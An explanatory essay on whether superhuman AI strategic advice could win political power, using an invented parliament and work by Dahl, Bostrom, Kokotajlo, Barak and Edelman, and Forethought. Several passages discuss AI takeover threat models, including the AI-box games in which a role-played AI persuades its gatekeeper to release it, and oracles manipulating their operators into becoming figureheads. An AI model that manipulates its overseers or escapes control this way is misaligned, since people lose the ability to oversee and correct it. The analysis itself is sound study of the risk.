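# Can superhuman strategic advice win political power? Negotiation, diplomacy, elections and coalition-building

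## What it would mean to win politically on advice alone

Advisory AI gives information and recommendations to a person, who alone decides, communicates with others and acts. Politicians already use it in modest ways. Writers on AI safety have argued for years about whether a system with a better grasp of strategy than any human could help someone with less money, fewer votes or fewer soldiers than their rivals persuade, bargain and build alliances well enough to win power and keep it. Bargaining theory, election research, diplomatic history and a growing number of experiments with AI are relevant to this question.

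### Advisers and delegates

In an invented parliament of 150 seats, a government needs 76 votes. The Conservatives hold 58 seats, the Social Democrats 45, the Centre party 31 and the Greens 16. Unless the two largest parties join forces, nobody can govern without the Centre, so its leader spends the week meeting with both of them. Between meetings she tells an AI system what each side offered, who hesitated over what, and which of her own members are restless. The system estimates what the Conservatives would concede, suggests an order for raising the issues and drafts her next offer. She discards half of this and returns to the talks, using the system as an AI adviser. It would be an AI delegate if she let it exchange messages with the other parties' staff and settle terms within limits she had set, without her approval at each step.

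*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) draws the line in the same place. In its bargaining experiment, an "Advisor" proposes a move that the person may accept, change or ignore, while a "Delegate" makes moves without asking. Between these is a "Coach", which comments on a move the person has already drafted. The Coach also counts as advice because it leaves every decision with the human. Most commercial chatbots work like the Advisor by default, according to the paper, so the Centre leader needs no special product.

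AI already gives crude advice on coalitions. When Romania's Social Democrats withdrew their support from the prime minister, Ilie Bolojan, journalists asked ChatGPT and Claude about the crisis, and Cotidianul's *Cum vede inteligența artificială criza politică din România* printed the answers. ChatGPT gave a 40% chance to a renegotiated coalition of Social Democrats and National Liberals under a new Liberal prime minister, 25% to a Liberal minority government with outside support from George Simion's party, AUR, 20% to a cabinet of technocrats and 15% to early elections. It also recommended that the president act as a neutral arbiter and press the parties to sign a written agreement with a mechanism for settling disputes. A competent commentator could have offered all of this. The journalists could give the models only public information, and coalition talks depend largely on what people say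 in private.

Leaders face a similar limit, because an adviser can work only with what they are willing to tell it. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often turns to AI for a second opinion, asking what others have done and whether his government should do the opposite. His spokesman assured critics that no security-sensitive information goes in, according to Telegraf.news' *Премьер-министра Швеции обвинили в том, что он «поддался ИИ-психозу»*.

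The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, calls an oracle, a system that only answers questions but has general ability far above the human level. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on the book, contrasts an oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. Bostrom thought the types could largely imitate one another. For example, a person could get much of what a genie would have done by asking an oracle for step-by-step instructions and following them. He also warned that an oracle working exactly as intended could give its operator enormous power.

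In politics the imitation is less exact than that argument implies. The Centre leader has to carry out the plan in person, in her own voice, while people watch her face. If the Conservative negotiator makes a surprising offer, she must respond before she can consult the system, and she can describe his reaction to it only from memory. An earpiece and a fast model would remove some of these difficulties, but she would still have to rely on her own reputation, patience and standing with her party's members.

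### What counts as winning

If the Centre was heading for the transport ministry and comes away with finance, it has a better deal. The Conservatives agreed to it and may have gained as well, perhaps because the Centre's leader discovered that they cared far more about farm policy than about the budget. To show that advice produced the Centre's gain, one compares the terms with those she would have reached without it.

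Winning an office or a vote means that she becomes prime minister or the chamber passes her bill. The rules fix the number of votes she needs, which is 76 in this parliament. Unlike a deal, which can please both parties, a win of this kind means that somebody else loses.

Lasting dominance means that a politician stays in control whatever her rivals do, through later elections, defections from her own side and attempts to unite against her. Its extreme form is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* treats this as relative to its time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, because it might require a position safe from future attacks as well as present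 ones. The head of a coalition government is nowhere near this, and neither were most of the politicians people would call dominant.

Evidence that advice improves deals is therefore not evidence that it can deliver dominance. Suppose an adviser raises a politician's chance of winning each contest from 50% to 70%, which would be a very large effect. If the contests were independent, her chance of winning ten in a row would be just under 3%. Even at 90% per contest, it would be about 35%. Real contests are not independent. A winner may gain resources that make the next win easier, or may alarm enough people to make it harder. We can't learn which from an experiment that ends after one negotiation.

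### Power and what it rests on

All of these wins require other people to change what they do. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl gave the definition that many political scientists still start from: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. In his example, a policeman who turns drivers off their usual route has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would keep right anyway.

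Dahl made the idea into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability if A does not. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate would vote for a tax rise with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one, then M is 0.3. If the appeal makes no difference, M is zero. Sociologists often prefer Max Weber's older definition, which Who Rules America's *studying power* sets beside Dahl's. For Weber, power is the chance of realising one's will even against the resistance of others. For the Centre leader, beating parties that are working to stop her is harder than nudging the Greens towards a bill they half liked.

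Dahl also separated the base of someone's power from the means of using it. The base is whatever a person can draw on, which for an American president includes jobs to hand out, the veto and influence with voters. Dahl called it "inert, passive" because it does nothing until somebody promises, threatens or asks. Material power is the part of the base that exists before any persuasion or bargaining begins, namely money, armed force, territory, votes already held and legal office. Social skill is the ability to persuade, bargain, read others' intentions, and form or split alliances. The boundary is a little untidy, since Dahl also counted charm and charisma as part of the base, but it is usable. An AI adviser can change how the Centre's leader uses the party's 31 seats this week, but it cannot add to them. The dispute over advisory AI is largely about how far better use of a small base can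 beat ordinary use of a large one.

The two kinds of power can also be converted into each other. If the Centre leader talks her way into the premiership, she has turned social skill into legal office, a form of material power, and next year she bargains from that position. Any argument that someone can win on advice alone has to include a conversion like this, because a person who relies only on persuasion has to keep persuading people.

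Coercive backing is the force, or credible threat of force, that stands behind someone's authority even when nobody uses it. Lorry drivers stop when Dahl's policeman raises his hand partly because fines, courts and other police officers back him up. The Centre leader acquires coercive backing on the day she takes office, because the state's officials will enforce what her government lawfully decides. This backing is temporary, and if she refused to leave after losing a vote of confidence, it would matter a great deal whether the police still took her orders.

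Dahl's essay also raises a puzzle about advisers. He imagined a company president whose top officials instantly obey every new policy he announces. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had proposed each of those policies to the president first, which makes it unclear who runs the company. Dahl defined power only as a relation among people, so he never had to decide what to say if the sales department were a machine. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* draws a useful line between an "AI advisor" and an "AI CEO". With an AI advisor, humans make the decision, and the system must be able to explain how its recommendation improves something they can interpret, such as revenue or market share. With an AI CEO, people have to follow a plan on trust because its only justification is a vast tree of possible replies, as with a queen sacrifice in chess.

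The further a plan goes beyond what human strategists could devise, the harder it is for a political leader to check. A leader who can't check a plan has trouble explaining it to the colleagues whose votes she needs. Advice she can judge for herself may be closer to what a very good human strategist would have told her.

### The standard of comparison

A leader who consults an AI and then wins might have won without it. Politicians at her level already have pollsters, lawyers, party whips and old friends who have sat through a dozen coalition talks, so the fair measure is what the AI adds to their help. Dahl's subtraction still applies, but the baseline is the leader with her usual staff. Suppose, for illustration, that the Centre leader would become premier with probability 0.30 on her own, 0.45 with her usual staff, and 0.55 with both staff and AI. The AI then adds 0.10. Comparing an AI-assisted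 novice with an unassisted one would have suggested a gain of 0.25 or more.

Some of what AI does for politicians now is ordinary staff work. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* recalls that South Korean president Lee Jae Myung said, before he took office, that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. Such work saves time, but it is some way from predicting which rival will defect.

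The other half of the standard is that rivals also have AI. Barak and Edelman make this point about takeover scenarios, where they think the relevant contest is between an autonomous AI and humans with AI tools of their own. The same applies between two politicians. In the example, if the Conservatives also start consulting a system between meetings, the Centre leader's 0.55 might fall back to 0.48, and her adviser's net benefit to 0.03. The size of the drop depends on whether her system is better than theirs, for how long, and what they are fighting over. Good advice on both sides of a deal can leave both better off, since each may find trades the other had missed, but only one person can be premier.

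The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that South Korea's President Lee published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies may attend cabinet meetings. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, also consulted Gemini. She reported that its answer included a warning that his argument, which rested on the president's supervisory authority, could threaten the agencies' political neutrality, and she accused him of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. Both sides used the same public product, and both got support for their position. This is one anecdote, and the dispute was more legal than strategic, but it fairly illustrates what happens when everybody has the tool. Donald Trump was asked in September how he uses AI, and he confirmed that he does but declined to say more. If many leaders do the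 same, outsiders will find it hard to measure what advice contributes, because they will not know who had it.

Language models are strong and getting stronger. They have reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and have outperformed human debaters in randomised tournaments, according to the research that Zhu and colleagues survey. But the same chatbot can give different answers to an identical question, a weakness that two Carnegie Endowment researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, have stressed in the political setting. Games and debates also have fixed rules and a clear end, and it is much less settled whether a system could guide a party through several years of politics, with its scandals and recessions.

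### Where the views part

There are three main positions on whether advice alone could win political power. The most alarming is that social skill far enough above the human level would be sufficient by itself, and Bostrom's list of the "superpowers" an AI might develop includes both social manipulation and strategising. Barak and Edelman make the clearest case for the opposite view, that greater strategic intelligence soon stops helping because large human systems are chaotic and quickly become unpredictable even to a superior mind. A third, more sociological position is that advice can matter a good deal but is likely mainly to enlarge power that people already hold, since those with money and office can buy better systems and act on more of what they recommend. Their supporters disagree about how much a skilled bargainer can extract from a party that can do without a deal, whether each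 further gain in skill keeps helping, whether rivals will notice a run of victories in time to unite against the winner, and whether a position built on agreements can last once somebody with force decides to break one.

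## The view that superior social strategy could be enough

The most alarming position is that social skill far above the human level could win power by itself. It comes mostly from Nick Bostrom and from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2020 for the research group AI Impacts about small conquering armies. Both were thinking mainly of an AI that acts for itself, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to a politician with an adviser.

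### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world, and calls sufficient excellence at any of them a superpower. Four of them are improving its own intelligence, hacking, inventing technology and making money. The two that bear on politics are "strategizing", which covers planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach a distant goal against intelligent opposition, and "social manipulation", which covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them. He says the uses of social manipulation include recruiting human supporters and persuading states to adopt a course of action.

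For these powers in technology and economic output, a system has to exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For strategy and manipulation, Bostrom compares it only with its rivals and the people it wants to influence, which is an easier standard to meet. For a party leader, those rivals and targets number a few dozen. But he also concludes that only one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, so if two rival leaders consulted equally good systems, neither would have one.

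Social skill matters less in his takeover story than the list suggests. The machine persuades or pays people to serve as its "legs and hands", but only until it can build machinery of its own, and it then takes over with weapons or sheer industrial expansion. He mentions hijacking political processes as an alternative but thinks it may be unnecessarily slow. He comes closest to describing victory by persuasion in chapter 5, where a frontrunner gets other nations to disarm by winning over most of their people with a brilliant propaganda campaign for global unity. To make this plausible, he assumes a technological lead even greater than one he has just called "almost magical".

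Chapter 10 is more directly about advice. Bostrom writes that an oracle could give its operator "a decisive strategic advantage", but he does not specify how she would get it. She might ask the oracle how to win over a parliament, but she might equally ask it for the design of a weapon and then win by force.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the premise that a large gain in intelligence must bring a comparable gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small improvement in brains that separates humans from other animals. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, a question Katja Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes on a chapter of Bostrom's book.

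### The argument in four steps

The political version of the argument has four steps. The first is that contests depend on who joins whom. In the invented parliament, the Centre's 31 seats and the Social Democrats' 45 add up to exactly the 76 needed for a majority, so an agreement between them creates a government that a single defector can bring down.

People join a coalition because of what they believe and what they are offered. For example, the Social Democrats may accept a Centre premier if they believe the alternative is a Conservative one, and if they get the health and housing ministries in return.

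The third step is that a better strategist finds offers and arguments that others miss. Ministries, policies and timetables combine in thousands of ways, and a tired negotiating team considers only a few. An adviser can help with this, although Barak and Edelman would reply that looking further ahead soon stops being useful in systems as chaotic as human politics.

Finally, each win supplies resources for the next. In Bengal in 1757, Robert Clive, an East India Company officer with about 3,000 soldiers, made a deal with Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal's ruler and kept a large part of it out of the decisive battle. The victory brought the Company £2.5 million immediately. Within a decade the Company also had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for further conquest.

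The argument depends most on its fourth step. Hardly anyone doubts that clever bargaining sometimes wins a deal or an office, but a weak actor who gains nothing lasting from each win has to start again from the same small base. The advised politician with a 70% chance in each contest would almost never win ten in a row if the contests were independent. If every win instead doubled her odds in the next contest (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), they would rise from 7 to 3, a 70% chance, to 14 to 3, or 82%, and then to 28 to 3, or 90%. Her chance of winning all ten would be about 47%. If every win halved her odds, because it alarmed others into uniting against her, she would have a 3% chance of winning even four in a row.

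The numbers are invented, but they also show that compounding helps anyone who wins early. Without an adviser, she would start at 50%, and the same doubling would give her a 21% chance of winning all ten contests, compared with about 0.1% if the contests were independent. A rival who starts with more money or votes also benefits from compounding.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Compounding has some real historical precedents. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo asked how a few hundred Europeans came to rule millions of people in the early sixteenth century. He took his figures from Wikipedia and warned that he was not a historian.

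Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. On the way, he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He entered the city as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then revolted and drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala, a city whose people had already been thinking of rebellion, and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

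Spaniards made up around 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Cortés had used diplomacy to enlarge his force at least eightyfold, and he could not have besieged the city without the allies he gained.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached Inca territory in 1532. He got close to the emperor by promising peace and useful information, seized him in an ambush and gave orders through him for months. Pizarro then murdered the emperor and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. Spanish dominance was complete only in 1572, after several rebellions.

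The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, again with help from local allies whom Kokotajlo considers crucial.

Kokotajlo credits the conquests to both technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning". He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. In his view, the Spaniards had the advantage of experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for a century. An AI adviser could supply something like that experience, and Kokotajlo makes the connection himself, imagining a conflict of "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers"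 that the advised side wins.

To test advice on its own, though, we would have to reverse his thought experiment and imagine the 500 Spaniards with their cunning but without their steel, horses and guns. Tlaxcala probably would not have allied with them on the same terms, since their weapons were much of what they had to offer. Cortés is good evidence that a small force can grow by making alliances, but he started with something that local rulers could not get elsewhere.

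### Disease, steel and civil war

Readers of the post pressed the objection about disease hardest. European infections eventually killed most of the population of the Americas, and losses on that scale may destroy a society's chain of command as well as its army. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox spread through Mexico only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital, that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that the defenders still fielded an enormous army in 1521. He added that even if the Aztecs had lost 90% of their strength, a tiny force would still have beaten a far larger one. Afonso's enemies suffered no such epidemic. The timing argument is weaker for Peru, where plague arrived before Pizarro did. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reported that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

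Weapons are harder to dismiss. Steel armour and horses were new to both American empires, and small groups of cavalry could rout thousands of men on foot who had no time to learn how to stop a charge. Kokotajlo accepts this as half of the explanation, but points out that armoured men could still die and that gunpowder was scarce. He again cites Afonso, some of whose enemies had more cannons than the Portuguese. But he grants that Portuguese ships, armour and cannons were better made, and better ships are a large advantage in a war for ports.

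Pizarro also arrived in the middle of an Inca civil war. This can be treated as luck, or exploiting other people's quarrels can be counted as diplomatic skill. A problem for the second reading is that the invaders were divided too. Cortés was defying his superiors, and Pizarro's men fought one another halfway through the conquest, yet no local ruler successfully played the Spanish factions against each other. Kokotajlo raises this puzzle and answers that cunning explains it in part, "but mostly other things". This is a large concession, because splitting an opponent's coalition while holding one's own together is the skill that a political adviser would need to improve.

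The Spanish accounts may also exaggerate Cortés's skill as a diplomat. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, warns that they recast the conquest as a just war and infantilised the native population to excuse it. Writers with that motive had reason to make Mexican rulers look easy to fool.

### Persuading one person, or many

Kokotajlo is more cautious about persuasion than about conquest. His essay *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which he labelled speculation, considers systems that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve, so that public reasoning would get worse without collapsing. His main worry was that people would use such tools on themselves and become more convinced of what they already believed. That would make a coalition-builder's own supporters easier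 to keep and everyone else's harder to win.

An earlier informal test involved persuading a single person. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, began playing the part of an AI locked inside a computer. A volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could let it out, and the two typed messages to each other for at least two hours. To keep the stake money, the gatekeeper only had to refuse until the end. Yudkowsky won the first two games and one of three later games played for larger sums.

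These AI-box games show little. There were only five, and the gatekeepers were volunteers. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost. Someone who releases a pretend AI also gives up far less than a politician who gives up a ministry. And Yudkowsky had two hours of the gatekeeper's attention with no rival arguing the other side, which few politicians ever get. At most, the games are evidence against being certain that text alone could never persuade you to let the AI out.

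### From an AI that acts to one that advises

More recent versions of the argument require less than Bostrom's superintelligence. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The skills involved are predicting what people and groups will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over several years. Such an agent could be poor at many other things, because it could pay or persuade people to do them.

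In the discussion under the post, its author said the term does not mean superior strategic reasoning. An agent on a laptop with no means to act does not qualify, however well it reasons. The definition therefore already includes resources that an adviser's user may lack. One reader suggested that an agent might never overtake the best human groups if those groups also improved by using strategically brilliant AI systems. The author accepted this as possible in principle but did not rely on it, because AI agents could adopt most of the same aids.

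*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets a still lower bar, arguing that an AI needs only enough persuasive skill to win over the head of an AI company, who is already inclined to expect good things from the technology. An adviser could similarly win over the politician who consults it. Bostrom warned that an oracle could be extremely dangerous for its operator, since a system with great manipulative skill might need very little communication to control her. In that case the politician would not be the winner. Kokotajlo's war of advised humans ends the same way, with the advisers "somehow" becoming the real rulers.

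Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the restatement of this view that applies most directly to human users of AI. It covers political strategy and propaganda, but focuses on a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI.

A person advised by an AI could do much of what an AI acting directly would do well, such as predicting who will defect or finding an offer that keeps them. An AI acting directly could also hold thousands of conversations at once, which a party leader cannot. Bostrom's account of why human conspirators hesitate suggests a deeper difference. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can do the same to the remaining fifteen, so everyone has a reason not to begin. Bostrom thinks a single AI would escape this problem because it has no members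 who could turn on one another. A politician with an AI adviser still has the problem, because her power depends on other people's support. The adviser may tell her who is wavering, but her deputy can consult his own AI about her.

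## The view that social skill soon reaches a ceiling

The fullest case against the alarming view is a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. It mainly addresses the fear that an AI with its own plans would outwit humanity and take control, rather than the case of a politician with an AI adviser. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative jobs, including hacking and marketing, but they argue that superior intelligence helps much less with leading a country or a company than with designing a bridge. When they posted the essay on LessWrong, they noted that its views were closer to Barak's than to Edelman's, and Edelman conceded some points in the discussion that followed.

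### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals by whether anyone can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before construction. Raising a company's market value over ten years is a long-term goal because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. The distinction also depends on the time required, the number of people involved and the complexity of the plan. They mention winning political campaigns in several countries as one step that a long-term planner might need to take.

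In the invented parliament, getting the Social Democrats to sign an agreement by Friday is close to a short-term goal, because the Centre leader will know that day whether her offer worked. Staying in office through the next two elections is a long-term goal. On this argument, an AI could be very good at helping a politician win single deals and still add little to their chance of lasting dominance.

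### Why forecasts stop improving

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that extra intelligence stops improving predictions once they reach far enough ahead. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin over a few days, but the margin shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until the model does no better than the rule. They expect the same in politics and business, where small differences at the start can have large effects and the people involved are hard to predict.

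They give no formula, but the usual arithmetic for chaotic systems shows how quickly the returns can fall. Let δ be the adviser's error in describing the present situation, suppose that this error doubles every d weeks, and let Δ be the error at which a forecast becomes useless. The forecast then stays useful for

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

weeks. If the error doubles every week, an adviser with a tenth of the initial error can see only 3.3 weeks further ahead, and one with a thousandth of it just under ten weeks. Politics doesn't obey such a neat law, and Barak and Edelman don't claim that it is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. The formula also shows why a short extension might matter, because 3.3 extra weeks could cover an entire coalition negotiation. A leader who sees a rebellion coming a week before her rivals do has time to buy it off.

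Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, raised a more technical objection on LessWrong. She wrote that systems that stay within bounds lose all information about their starting point, but wealth and technology have kept growing. A planner could therefore aim to accumulate them over decades without foreseeing each event on the way. Barak replied that a fairly simple baseline captures the predictable part of such a process, and that the rest is noise in the long run. Kosoy's point applies better to a company or a state than to the Centre party, which can't win more than 150 seats.

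Another reader suggested that a superintelligence with no advantage in long plans would make short ones. In politics, such an adviser would rarely look beyond the next month, and its user would win one modest contest after another. Unpredictability alone would not stop the user if each win made the next one easier.

### How developers train a strategist

Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could train an AI to plan over long periods. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. They wrote in 2022 that the method had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. That premise is now out of date, because developers routinely use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve mathematical problems, write software and use tools over long sequences of steps.

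Their more general point about long horizons still applies to politics. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps to a reward is (1 − p)^H. With p at 5%, that is about 60% for ten steps and 0.6% for a hundred, so a system with a distant goal gets hardly any signal to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, and a programming task can be almost as easy to repeat. But nobody can rerun the week in which the Centre leader chose between two partners, and she may have to wait four years to learn whether she chose well. A model can learn about long political careers by reading about them, as people do, but it gets no practice that way.

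### The AI boss and the AI adviser

To test their view, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They think the all-AI firm would have no insurmountable advantage, because people with good short-term tools could match most of what a long-range AI planner could do.

They are much more doubtful about AI chief executives than about AI advisers. They see "little to no evidence" for the elaborate strategies that an AI chief executive would pursue, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one blindly. They say only that the evidence for AI advisers on high-level strategy is weaker than for AI in routine decisions, and they call such advisers' usefulness "certainly plausible". They also expect AI to give decision-makers valuable analysis. The essay therefore does not argue that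 political advice from AI must be useless.

One of their arguments even supports the case for advice. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, which is why undergraduates can learn the quantum mechanics that took humanity thousands of years to discover. An adviser might similarly find a combination of ministries and policies whose merits the Centre leader can see in five minutes. The argument does not apply to plans she has to take on trust.

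Chess is a less comfortable precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since programs became much stronger again, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. A party leader is still useful, because the other parties have to deal with her and decide whether to believe her. One reader on LessWrong argued that, for this reason, people with AI advisers would beat an equally capable AI acting alone in many struggles for power. Another asked how easily a human with an AI adviser might become an AI with "a human peripheral".

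### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman think that AI's main advantage is processing a lot of information quickly, and that IQ-type scores roughly measure this ability in people. They reason that if this ability were the key to leading a country or a company, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. In the essay's only data on leaders, which come from the Swedish army, their average scores are much lower.

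The scores come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked Swedish registers of politicians to the army's enlistment tests. Men born between 1951 and 1980 took the tests at 18 or 19. The written test, which covers problem-solving, numbers, language, spatial reasoning and technology, gives a score from 1 to 9. The middle fifth of men get a 5 and the top 4% get a 9. Barak and Edelman copied these scores correctly but left out a second column, which gives leadership scores. Army psychologists interviewed everyone who got at least 5 on the written test and based these scores on their social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

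| Group (men, 2011) | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| University economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The average man scores 5.1 on the first measure and 5.3 on the second. Economists fall from second place to last on leadership, and the heads of large firms move to the top. The rest are so close together that their order means little. The choice of years also matters a little. When the elections from 1991 to 2010 are pooled, mayors average 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7 on the cognitive test.

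Neither score measures political skill directly. Someone can be excellent at spatial puzzles and bad at guessing which colleague will defect. The leadership score probably comes closer, but it is a psychologist's impression of a teenager who might become an officer.

A better reason to doubt the inference is that parties and firms choose leaders for many qualities at once. As one reader pointed out, if any other trait matters, selecting for it lowers the average cognitive score of those chosen. Suppose that suitability and cognitive ability are normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.25, and that large firms choose the best-suited person in every thousand. Those people would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only 0.84 in cognitive ability. Barak and Edelman put the real heads of large firms at about 0.85. Their data are therefore consistent with cognitive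 ability being a modest but real help to leaders.

A small gain in suitability can matter a great deal among top candidates. If the same correlation holds and the relationship is linear, which nobody has tested at such extremes, an adviser that added four standard deviations to a leader's cognitive ability would add one to her suitability. That would turn a one-in-a-thousand candidate into roughly a one-in-46,000 candidate. She would also keep her charm, stamina and reputation, which an AI in sole charge would have to replace.

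Other results from Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that the test measures something that matters in politics. Across the pooled elections, unsuccessful candidates for local councils average 5.6 on the cognitive test, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Elected politicians outscore their own siblings by 70% as much as they outscore the population, so family background explains only part of their advantage. Among company heads, average scores rise with firm size. None of this proves that cleverer people lead better, because parties and boards may simply like to promote them.

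The scores are even weaker evidence about a system far outside the human range. Luck and charisma might outweigh differences in intelligence among very clever people, while a much larger difference could still matter. Barak and Edelman think a second leap like the one that separated humans from other animals is unlikely. In their view, individual intelligence stopped being the bottleneck once people had language and could build on one another's work, and Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later. This argument rests on history and doesn't depend on the Swedish data.

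Commenting as benedelman, Edelman accepted that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He had found little good evidence on how intelligence affects long-range planning, and called this a major source of his uncertainty about the whole thesis. He added that even if more intelligent chief executives did perform better, ordinary ones might get the same benefit from short-term AI tools. If so, an AI takeover is less likely, but AI advice is more likely to give a strong advantage, at least until rivals get the same tools.

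### The dog and the bone

Barak and Edelman discuss social manipulation in only a few lines. They write that anyone who has tried to get a dog to give up a bone, or a child to give up a toy, knows that an advantage in intelligence soon stops helping. They offer no other evidence.

One reader replied that he was clearly better at getting a bone from a dog than another dog would be, because he could distract it or offer it something it wanted more. He added that skilled persuaders find the point a person's opinion depends on and address it, and that in his experience intelligence helps people learn to do this. He thought the returns to intelligence might diminish but did not look negligible. Another reader noted that nobody can argue a rock into anything, because a rock is too simple to be convinced. Adults have many more beliefs and wishes than dogs, which gives a persuader more to work with.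 But adults also know that politicians are trying to persuade them, and they can leave the room.

The AI systems that have outperformed human debaters are evidence against the idea that extra skill adds little to persuasion. But a listener who changes her mind after a debate usually gives up nothing, unlike the dog, which loses its bone. The Social Democrats might agree with every word of the Centre leader's case for taking the finance ministry and still want it for themselves. If she offers them health and housing instead, she is proposing a trade, as the reader did with his dog, and she needs to have something they want.

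### Three reasons for a ceiling

People in this debate give three separate reasons for a ceiling, and these affect an advised politician in different ways. One is unpredictability, which limits her most over long periods. Good advice can help her a lot with next Tuesday's vote but only a little with the election after next.

Other people's interests would limit the Centre leader even if she could predict everything. Suppose the Greens' members would throw out any leader who accepted a new nuclear power station. A perfect adviser would tell her sooner that the Greens will refuse, and might suggest a coalition without them, but it could not get her both the power station and their 16 votes. In bargaining theory, no party that understands its position will accept a deal worse than its outside option. Skill can do more when the obstacle is a mistaken belief, for example if the Social Democrats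 are holding out for a Conservative offer that will never come.

Good advice for her opponents reduces the lead that her own adviser gives her, though she is no less skilful. Advice can also help a weaker player catch up, as PHOLUS, an AI adviser for the board game Diplomacy, has done for some novices facing experienced players. Edelman applied the same reasoning to a hostile AI. He thought people could hold it in check through coordination and deterrence, provided it was not much more capable than its human-run adversaries. A party that could pay for a much better system than its rivals had would escape this limit for as long as its lead lasted.

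## The view that advice mainly enlarges power people already hold

On the third view, an AI adviser mainly increases the power its user already has, so the people to worry about are those who start with office, money or an army. The invented parliament shows why this is plausible. Any two of the Conservatives, the Social Democrats and the Centre can form a majority, but no majority ever depends on the Greens' 16 seats. A superb adviser could help the Centre leader play the two larger parties off against each other. The Greens' leader could do much less with the same system. Even with its help, her best move might be to offer her party's votes to an alliance of the Social Democrats and the Centre, as insurance against a single rebel. That might win her a concession on railways, but almost certainly not the premiership.

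### What exclusive access would add

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the most detailed version of this view. It assumes AI far more capable than today's, better than the top human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. Forethought thinks the people most likely to seize power with such AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build it. It expects that rival actors could keep one another in check if everyone had these systems, but worries about a few people having them when nobody else does.

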